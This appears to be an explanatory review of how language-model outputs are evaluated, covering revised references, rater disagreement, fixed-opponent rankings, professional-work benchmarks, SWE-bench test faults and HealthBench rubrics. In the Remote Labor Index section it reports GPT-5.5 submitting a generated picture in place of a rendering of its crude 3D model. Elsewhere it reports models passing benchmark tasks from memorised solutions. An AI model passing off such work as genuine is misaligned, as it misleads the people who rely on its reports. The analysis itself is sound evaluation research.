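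Comparing two responses is also difficult because a revision of one tends to resemble that response, as the researchers found when they revised each separately. They also tried revising both into one text, but the reviser tended to combine them illogically. The final method revises one response, chosen at random, and shows the reviser the other as a possible source of improvements.

Zhang and colleagues defend this with an example. Suppose one response has an error and two good passages, and the other has the same two passages and a third good one. The reviser starts from the first response, removes the error and adds the third passage, so the reference matches the better response. If the reviser misses the error, the reference contains everything in both responses and is equally close to each.

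Revising one of the two responses to make a reference works when good responses share material, as two explanations of a tax rule would. Two stories with different plots may share nothing, and the revision will then stay close to whichever story was picked at random. Random selection is fair on average over many pairs, but it can still decide a particular verdict. It can't have decided most verdicts on MT-Bench, because agreement with people would then have been near 50% instead of 83%. A direct test for stories would repeat each comparison with the other response revised and count how many verdicts change.

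The researchers ran several checks of their own:

- **Order.** They swapped the order in which GPT-4 read the two LLMBar responses. Its verdict changed in 17.9% of pairs without a reference, 11.2% with a direct answer and 7.9% with a revision.
- **Cost.** RevisEval calls a model twice. A majority vote over three GPT-4 judgments without a reference reached 74.9% on LLMBar, well below the 79.0% with a revision, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.
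- **Quality of the revisions.** GPT-4o rated the correctness of the LLMBar revisions at 4.75 out of 5, compared with about 3.2 for the original responses. GPT-4o comes from the same developer as the reviser, so it may overlook the same errors.

Shared errors are a particular concern when one model both revises and judges, as GPT-4 did in the main tests. If it misses a mistake while revising, the mistake stays in the reference and may seem to confirm the response. The researchers reply that a failed revision should leave the judge no less accurate than it would be without a reference. Their results on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, support this. GPT-4 picked the correct answer over a wrong one in 68.6% of pairs without a reference, 55.8% with its own answer as the reference and 69.2% with a revision. The model's own wrong answers misled the judge, as Krumdick and colleagues found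 for finance questions, whereas revisions barely changed its accuracy.

Researchers can detect factual errors that a reviser and a judge share, because factual correctness has a standard outside the models. If the reviser writes ornate prose and the judge rates it highly, only readers can show that this is a mistake, and they may not agree.

### Readers who disagree

Most tests of a measure use too few ratings per response to distinguish a careless rater from a real difference in taste. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings per item for Infinity-Chat, a dataset of open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. More than half of the requests call for creative writing, such as metaphors, advertisements and short stories. For each of 50 requests, raters scored 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of responses on a five-point scale,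 from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. Altogether, 2,296 people gave 31,250 ratings.

The researchers measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all 25 raters choose the same option and highest when they spread evenly across all five. Most pairs had entropy toward the high end, and on some pairs nearly equal numbers of raters chose each option.

They then compared the average human rating with three kinds of automatic score. The table shows the rank correlation for one example of each kind. The score in the last row measures only how predictable the text is to Llama 3.1 70B, without judging its quality.

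| Score | All 750 responses | Most disputed 16% | All 500 pairs | Most disputed 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.434 | 0.367 | 0.239 | 0.032 |
| Reward model from Tülu 3 | 0.462 | 0.323 | 0.404 | 0.169 |
| Predictability of the text | 0.370 | 0.194 | 0.428 | 0.285 |

On disputed pairs, GPT-4o's scores were almost unrelated to the average preference. Even on all pairs, GPT-4o did worse than predictability. One likely reason is that it scored each response separately from 1 to 5, so many pairs must have tied.

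Jiang and colleagues conclude that judges and reward models align less well with people when people disagree with each other. But part of the drop would occur even with a perfect judge. The raters' average on a disputed pair is close to neutral by definition, so the averages differ little between disputed pairs. More of that difference is therefore due to chance in who rated each pair.

Suppose the true share of readers who prefer the first response varies across all pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, but only 5 points across the disputed ones. Twenty-five raters measure each share with an error of about 10 points. The correlation of a perfect judge with the measured shares is then

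20 / √(20² + 10²) ≈ 0.89 for all pairs, and 5 / √(5² + 10²) ≈ 0.45 for disputed pairs

The numbers are invented, but they show that the fall from 0.239 to 0.032 overstates how much worse the judge became. The results for single responses fit this explanation. Two responses can both divide raters and still have different average ratings, and GPT-4o's correlation fell much less for single responses.

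More raters would reduce the measurement error but not the disagreement. If 13 of 25 readers prefer one story and 12 prefer the other, a judge that picks the majority's choice is correct by the usual standard, even though nearly half the readers disagree. Averaging ratings of individual stories also hides disagreement, because a story that half its readers rate 5 and half rate 1 has the same average as one that everybody rates 3. A reference can help a judge predict the average rating, but that average may not match any reader's opinion.

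The paper is better known for claiming that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the evidence for this claim, partly because the original study did not measure how similar human answers would be, but they don't dispute the ratings. In their own data on the paper's best-known example, metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses from 15 models still compared time to a river. A model-written reference for that request will therefore usually mention a river, and scoring responses by their similarity to it will penalize a writer who thought of something else.

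### Creative writing in 2026

Newer judges have not solved this problem. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected ratings of 100 short stories written by people and 100 written by five language models. Neither the readers nor the LLM judge knew who wrote each story. Readers rated the two groups about equally creative, giving the human stories 3.16 out of 5 and the model stories 3.27. The judge gave every model story a 5 for creativity, so it could not separate the good ones from the rest.

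On the human stories, the judge's scores varied more but followed the readers' only weakly. Kendall's tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Readers' creativity ratings were closely related to their ratings of novelty and surprise, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration and unrelated to surprise. A reviser that also linked creativity to elaboration would probably add detail to a story, and a judge with the same bias would then count that detail as missing from the original. Tutone and colleagues did not test revised references, but their results suggest that RevisEval could have this problem on stories that are already fluent.

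LLM judges are more useful for comparing story-writing systems than for comparing individual stories. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that LLM judges' assessments correlate highly with people's when ranking systems, but moderately to weakly for single stories. It also cautions that the reliability of any evaluator of creative writing depends on "a consensus that does not always exist".

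Many studies create that consensus by averaging. *LLM Review* (2026) averages nine students' ratings into one "human consensus score" per science fiction story, and *CLIN* (2026) does the same with five raters of Persian literary texts. Others filter out disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs of creative texts on which at least two of three professional evaluators agreed and the scores differed by at least one point on a 0-to-3 scale. Filtering gives the judges a clear target but removes many of the close decisions that a developer comparing two good models would face.

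Averaging can also make a judge look more reliable than a person. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), annotators labeled 100 stories for genre, style, tone and qualities such as completeness. Overall, they agreed with each other 91.6% of the time, and an LLM judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. On the more subjective labels, the judge agreed with the annotators slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But the study compared the judge with the annotators' combined verdict and compared the annotators only with one another, so it lacked a fair human baseline like HREF's leave-one-out figure.

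## Model rankings: every model compared with one fixed opponent

A developer choosing among many models needs a ranking. Two widely used benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, produce one by comparing every model with a fixed opponent. AlpacaEval has 805 general instructions, and an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 500 difficult requests, such as software problems and logic puzzles, and 250 creative writing requests. Its judge chooses among five verdicts, from a clear win to a clear loss. Both benchmarks rank the models by win rate.

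Rankings use a single opponent to reduce the number of judgments, since the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models. For 22 models and Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, comparing every pair takes 173,250 judgments, while using one opponent takes 15,750. For 44 models, the totals are 709,500 and 32,250.

### Twenty-two opponents and five judges

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much the choice of opponent matters. They had five judges compare all pairs of 22 models on Arena-Hard, which took over 850,000 comparisons. For each judge, they built 22 rankings, each using only the comparisons against one model. The table shows how closely the rankings agree with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena votes, measured by Kendall's tau.

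| Judge | All pairs | Worst opponent | Average opponent | Best opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 0.32 (o3) | 0.48 | 0.58 (Qwen3 32B) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 0.31 (o3) | 0.51 | 0.59 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.20 (o3) | 0.41 | 0.50 (Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B) |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.43 | 0.30 (o3) | 0.42 | 0.51 (QwQ 32B) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 | 0.26 (o3) | 0.34 | 0.42 (Qwen3 235B) |

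OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst opponent with every judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, a ranking based on o3 ordered about 34% of model pairs differently from the human ranking, compared with 21% for a ranking based on Qwen3 32B. The gap between the best and worst opponent was 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge. The gap between the best and worst judge was 0.18 when they compared all pairs, so choosing the opponent carefully matters as much as choosing the judge carefully.

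The right-hand column is too optimistic because a tester can't know in advance which opponent will do best. Some of these opponents must also have done well by chance, since each uses only a small part of the comparisons behind the all-pairs ranking, yet the best produced rankings closer to people's than that one. The average opponent did about as well as comparing all pairs, so the safest lesson is to avoid o3 as the opponent.

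Don-Yehiya and colleagues go further and recommend a mid-ranked model as the opponent. Their evidence is clearer for agreement with the judge's own all-pairs ranking than for agreement with the human ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B reached a tau of 0.96 with the all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.82 for o3 and 0.83 for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models. But Llama 4 Maverick's agreement with the human ranking was 0.45, only slightly below the average opponent's.

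A weak opponent reduced agreement with the all-pairs ranking more in a second test, which used 11 models on AlpacaEval. With Falcon 40B, an early model far behind most of the others, as the fixed opponent, tau was only 0.60, compared with 0.96 for two other opponents. The preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which appears to be AlpacaEval's own fixed opponent, gave the second-lowest tau, 0.78.

### Why an extreme opponent wastes prompts

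On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all 21 other models, so those prompts are of little use for comparing the others.

A weak opponent causes the same problem in reverse. If models A and B beat it on 95% and 90% of prompts, and their results are independent, one wins and the other loses on 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14% of prompts. If two models instead beat a stronger opponent 55% and 50% of the time, this happens on half of the prompts.

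More differing verdicts don't guarantee an easier decision, because two models at 55% and 50% are much closer in strength than A and B. A fair comparison keeps the same two models and changes only the opponent. The Bradley-Terry formula, which converts strengths into chances of winning, gives these figures:

| Opponent | A wins | B wins | Verdicts differ | A's share of differing verdicts | Prompts needed |
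|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 90% | 14% | 68% | About 330 |
| Midway between A and B | 59% | 41% | 52% | 68% | About 90 |

The last column gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in A's favor. When the verdicts differ, A is the winner 68% of the time against either opponent, because this share depends only on the difference in strength between A and B. A well-matched opponent makes the verdicts differ more often, so the tester needs fewer prompts.

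Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure this effect directly. They define an opponent's informativeness as

informativeness = (cases where two models get different verdicts against the opponent) / (prompts × pairs of models)

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness was 45% for o3, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 61% for o3 Mini, the highest of the 22 opponents. o3 beat every other model on two thirds of the prompts, but its informativeness is above one third because a slight loss and a clear loss count as different verdicts. Across the 22 opponents, informativeness explained 59% of the variation in agreement with the all-pairs ranking.

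They also calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs. If the better of two models wins 55% of the prompts on which their verdicts differ, a tester needs 617 such prompts to tell them apart. That requires 1,012 prompts in total with the most informative opponent and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard has only 750. A test that also uses the size of each win still needs about 930. If the better model wins 60% of the differing prompts, the total falls to 251 with the most informative opponent and 341 with o3. Arena-Hard can therefore separate models that clearly differ, but not the close competitors that developers often want to compare.

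Adding opponents helps less than choosing one well. A single opponent picked at random had an average tau of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.82 for o3, the strongest model. Replacing o3 with a random opponent therefore raises tau by 0.10. Adding every other opponent after that raises it by at most 0.08, since tau is 1 by definition when all 22 models are opponents. That second gain may not bring the ranking closer to the human one, because the all-pairs rankings agreed with the human ranking hardly more than the average single-opponent ranking did.

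A tester doesn't need a full evaluation to find a suitable opponent. Estimates of informativeness from only ten prompts correlated at 0.86 or higher with the full results, and they reliably showed that the strongest and weakest models were poor choices. But which opponent counts as "middling" depends on the models being tested. An opponent that suits 22 models of mixed quality will be too weak for comparing the five best. With three models or fewer, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing every pair, because using an outside opponent saves no comparisons.

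### Judges with circular preferences

Ranking models through a common opponent assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on AlpacaEval in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences among three models were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, the rate was 21% to 23% in both cases.

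One cause is position bias, a judge's tendency to favor the response in a particular place in the prompt. Showing GPT-4 Turbo each pair in both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer violations than choosing the order at random. Some violations remained on prompts where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. It might, for example, prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for style and C to A for detail. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of circular preferences.

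Most of these contradictions disappear when the results are averaged. Across 20 models, the researchers found no case where model A beat B, B beat C and C beat A over the whole set of prompts. The win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, so they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but their win rates were 72% and 68%.

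The rankings also changed with the opponent. When each of the 20 models served as the opponent in turn, only 20% of the models had the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models kept their position between any two rankings. Xu and colleagues attribute these changes to non-transitive judging, but chance could also make closely matched models swap places.

A ranking can depend on the opponent even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose every answer has a quality from 0 to 10 and the judge always picks the better of two answers. A reliable model scores 5 on every prompt, while an uneven model scores 9 on half of them and 1 on the rest.

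| Quality of the opponent's answers | Reliable model's win rate | Uneven model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 0% | 50% |

The reliable model ranks first against the weak opponent but loses first place to the uneven model against the strong one. Both rankings are correct. A win rate measures how often a model's answers are better than the opponent's, so the choice of opponent sets the standard an answer has to meet. A developer whose users mainly need to avoid bad answers should prefer the ranking against the weak opponent.

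Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model faces every other and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the results into a ranking. It agreed with Chatbot Arena slightly more than AlpacaEval's own method did:

| Method | Kendall's tau | Kendall's tau, corrected for answer length |
|---|---|---|
| One opponent | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Round robin | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The round robin puts four or five more of the 190 pairs in the same order as people do, but it needs ten times as many comparisons. With so few models, that gain could be due to chance. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers takes almost no extra work and improves the order of about 18 pairs, which suggests that the choice of opponent may not be the biggest problem in a benchmark.

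A tournament with fewer comparisons gave nearly the same results as the round robin. It places each new model by binary search, starting near the middle of the ranking and moving up or down after each result. Placing a model among 20 others takes five comparisons instead of 20, each over the full set of prompts. It also pairs the new model with opponents close to its own strength, which are the most informative.

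### A professional's work as the opponent

A win rate of 60% against GPT-4 Turbo means little to a company deciding whether to use a model for its work. The company would rather know how the model compares with a person it might hire.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each project has a client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Three people compare an AI system's work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

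The researchers first tried rubrics, but found that some work, especially design work, could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. By comparing it with finished work, evaluators could notice faults that nobody had thought to list.

The best automation rate rose quickly:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
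| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November one from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The professionals' work stayed the same, which makes results from different years easier to compare than win rates against a changing series of models. But by July the testers had also improved the conditions, giving each system up to 24 hours per project, more professional software, and a second AI agent to criticize its work. Part of the increase reflects these better tools and larger budgets.

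In October 2025, the professional's work was too good for comparisons with it to separate the models. Manus passed six projects, and the next two systems passed five each. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare the AI systems' work directly, and calculated Elo scores from the results. A 400-point lead in Elo means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. They set the human score at 1,000, and the AI systems scored between 411 and 509. These scores could show progress even on projects that every system still failed.

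The low pass rate also makes the evaluators' 94.4% agreement less impressive, because two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95.1% of the time. High agreement is harder to reach by chance when about half of the work is acceptable, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI systems improved.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used a similar standard for shorter and more precisely specified tasks. Professionals from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, wrote requests based on their own work and supplied finished results. In the main test of 220 tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with the professional's without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. This is slightly short of equality with the professionals, which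 would give a rate above 50% because ties are counted along with wins.

Near that level, comparing models with a professional is about as informative as comparing them with a middling model. If results are independent, as assumed earlier, two models that pass 41% and 21% of the time get different verdicts on 45% of projects. At the pass rates of the two best systems in October 2025, the figure would be under 5%.

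Human judgment accounts for much of the cost of these tests, but replacing it is risky. The Center for AI Safety built an LLM judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens both sets of files and compares them. The researchers adjusted the judge to match the human pass rate on earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones. It put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge's figure was 18.8% and the human figure was 8.3%.

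Comparing the AI's work with a professional's did not prevent these errors, because the judge also had to inspect the AI's work properly. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom but submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of it. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover this. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. It could therefore help a developer choose a model, but not decide whether that model is good enough to replace paid work.

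GDPval's automated grader came closer to matching human graders. It agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other on 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders, and in a revised version of their paper, they warn that models often favor their own responses.

### When models pass the professional

A comparison with a professional's work stays valid after models overtake people, unlike similarity to a human translation, but it gradually stops separating the models. In later GDPval results, the best model won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons. If two future models reach 95% and 90%, the professional will be like the weak opponent in the earlier example, and the models will get different verdicts on about 14% of tasks.

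The automation rate also does not distinguish work that matches the professional's from work that is far better, and it depends on which professional set the standard. A second freelancer would probably fail to match the first on some projects, so a system can reach professional quality before its rate reaches 100%.

Patwardhan and colleagues planned for this by making the opponent replaceable. Once models beat the professionals too easily, testers can compare them with a stronger model instead. The benchmark can then rank models again, but the win rate no longer shows how their work compares with a person's.

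The testing firm Artificial Analysis already ranks models on GDPval's tasks without comparing their work with a human's. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of LLM judges compares pairs of models' work, and the firm calculates Elo scores from the results. It sets the score of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. This only anchors the scale, since adding the same amount to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. A lead of 100 points shows which model does better work, but the scores don't measure whether a client would accept either model's work.

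The Remote Labor Index keeps both kinds of information by placing professionals on the same Elo scale as the models. The human score depends on how often people and models beat each other, so it will become less precise once professionals rarely win. Testers will then need harder projects or better professionals to keep it meaningful.

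## Code and health advice: tests and checklists instead of a model answer

Comparing a model's work with a professional's requires people who can judge both. For code and health advice, testers often write down what good work must do so that a machine can check it. They run code against a test suite, and an LLM judge checks health advice against a rubric. Neither method requires the output to resemble an example, so in principle a solution nobody had thought of can get full marks.

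### One bug and two correct fixes

Django, a toolkit for building websites, checks each new username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is supposed to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the pattern also accepts a name followed by a line break. This happens because `$` in the programming language Python matches just before a closing line break as well as at the very end of the text.

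Grosse proposed the pattern `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, and Django's developers adopted `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. Both fix the bug, because `\Z` matches only at the very end of the string, and `^` and `\A` mean the same thing under Django's settings. But if a tester scored each pattern by how many character edits would turn it into the adopted one, Grosse's correct version would score the same as the original, faulty one, because each needs two.

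Running the patterns separates them at once. The table uses three names from Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of Django's own tests.

| Username | Correct result | Original pattern | Grosse's fix | Adopted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "glenn" | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| "jean marc" | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| "trailingnewline" and a line break | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |

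BLEU matched users' votes fairly well on coding requests from Chatbot Arena, but users voted for the answer they preferred, and a program can look convincing without working.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a repair

The Django bug is one of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure:

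1. The model receives the original bug report and the project's code from before the repair.
2. It edits the code without seeing the tests.
3. The testers run two sets of tests. Those in one set fail on the old code and pass with the accepted fix, so they show whether the bug is gone. Those in the other set pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether the edit broke something else.
4. The edit counts as a pass only if it passes every test in both sets.

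An edit that passes only some of the tests gets no partial credit. For example, Django has one username pattern for English letters and another for all alphabets, each with its own test, so an edit that repairs only one pattern fails.

### Tests that accept only one solution

When developers write tests for their own fix, the tests may require details that another correct fix would not share. One task in the original SWE-bench starts from a report that a setting in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has no effect. The developers decided to retire the setting, so their test requires a warning with exact wording, including the version in which the setting will be removed. The report that the model receives does not mention a warning.

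OpenAI created the Verified version to remove such tasks. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, three to each task, and dropped any task in which even one of the three found a serious problem. In 61.1% of tasks, at least one developer objected that the tests might reject valid solutions. These objections, together with vague descriptions and other faults, eliminated 68.3% of the tasks.

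Many faults remained after the screening. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the accepted fix that the description left open. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

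One of the faulty tasks requires a change to pylint, a tool that analyzes Python code, so that its diagrams show the types of variables. The accepted fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. A solution that draws the diagrams correctly but uses a different function name fails before any test runs.

The audit covered only hard tasks, so its percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%.

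Some models still passed these tests, probably because they had seen the solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced the username fix when given only the task's ID. A test that accepts a single solution favors models that have memorized it, so it can change the models' ranking as well as lower their scores.

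OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names. OpenAI's reviewers also found tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, which they considered the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

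### Code that passes but would not be merged

To find out how often tests accept inadequate work, researchers need people to review code that passed. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is the larger of two such studies by METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to code) by five AI models. Most of these patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and they weren't told which patches came from people.

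The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this correction, the acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Their reasons varied. Some patches did not fix the bug properly or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behavior aren't designed to detect.

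METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
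| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when scored by the tests but ties for last when scored by the maintainers, who rejected many of its patches for code quality. The tasks vary little in length, so these estimates involve extrapolation and the order of the models is uncertain. METR still considers the overall gap between the two columns robust.

Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments, so the gap doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR's earlier comparison used changes averaging over 500 lines, compared with 17 in this study, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

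METR also looked for valid patches that the tests had rejected, and found them for only one of 27 bugs. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI's engineers checked whether a correct fix could fail the tests, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would accept patches that had failed. Maintainers could reject a patch that failed an unfair test because it also had real faults. The 27 bugs were also not a random sample.

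### Scoring health advice with a rubric

Testers can't run health advice like a program, so OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, an independent analysis of the data, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria by 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. That is almost ten criteria per conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 reads the model's reply and decides which criteria it meets. The score is

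score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (total of the positive points)

and a result below zero counts as zero.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a short rubric. A clinician writes that a patient with hemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting, is bleeding into a joint. The patient's blood pressure keeps dropping despite treatment. The table's third column shows the points for a reply by Dr. Info, the researchers' own product. The last column shows what the same reply would earn if it began by telling the clinician to call the emergency team.

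| Criterion | Value | Actual reply | With a call for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for emergency help in the first two sentences | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of the clotting factor | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −3 | 17 |
| Score (total divided by 25) | | −0.12, counted as 0 | 0.68 |

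Including one sentence raises the score by 20 points because it earns the points for the first item and avoids the penalty for the second. A reply containing only that sentence would score 10/25, or 0.40, higher than the longer reply that omitted it. BLEU would count the sentence as just a few words among hundreds. Physicians can use the weights to specify which omissions are dangerous.

These scores depend on the judge. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1's decisions had a macro-F1 of 0.709 when compared with physicians' decisions, close to the agreement between physicians. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for criteria that a reply meets and one for criteria that it doesn't. Random guessing with a coin would give at most 0.5, so GPT-4.1 didn't agree especially well with the physicians, and neither did the physicians with each other.

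Changing the judge can also change the results. In Gumus's own benchmark, AI agents answer questions about what the medical literature shows about a treatment. When the agents could find the published review that answered the question, two judges from different model families agreed on 94% of decisions on individual criteria. But most of their disagreements were about one large penalty, for citing an irrelevant source, and this was enough to change the agents' ranking.

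### Physicians who score below the models

Physicians also answered HealthBench's questions, and their unaided answers scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians could improve replies from September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians' answers.

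The physicians' low scores may partly reflect how briefly they write. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, clinicians' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. A short answer has less room to mention many separate points, even when it contains what the patient most needs to know.

OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, concentrates on questions from clinicians. According to OpenMFM's review slides, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), the benchmark has 525 tasks, selected from 15,079 candidates with the help of 190 physicians, and at least three physicians reviewed each task. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 again outscored physicians, who this time had unlimited time and web access. The new benchmark also adjusts scores for answer length,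 according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. This should reduce the advantage of long answers, but it doesn't measure whether patients would be better off with the model's advice.

### Rubrics and reference answers compared

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether turning a good reference answer into a rubric works better than giving the answer directly to the judge. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations with GRPO, the method Chang and colleagues used with BLEU. The judge, GPT-4o mini, rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the training runs differed only in the information it received. The table shows scores on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

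| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a model-written rubric, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a model-written rubric, based on the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric written without the reference answer worked about as well as the answer itself, and a rubric written from the answer scored about four points higher than either. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's, but a gap of one point means little here, because a seemingly identical setup with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9% in one of the paper's comparisons and 37.2% in another.

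A better rubric-writing model can partly make up for missing reference answers. Without reference answers, rubrics written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics written by the smaller o3-mini led to 32.4%. With reference answers, o3-mini's rubrics led to 35.9%.

In the training data, a rubric can contain more than its reference. One chemistry question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The one-sentence reference answer gives ethanol but no explanation. The model that wrote the rubric made this a 5-point criterion and added others, such as explaining the role of polarity and discussing solubility constants. An answer that only repeated the reference would earn 5 of the 24 positive points. Nobody gave the model the correct explanation, so the other 19 points depend on its prior knowledge.

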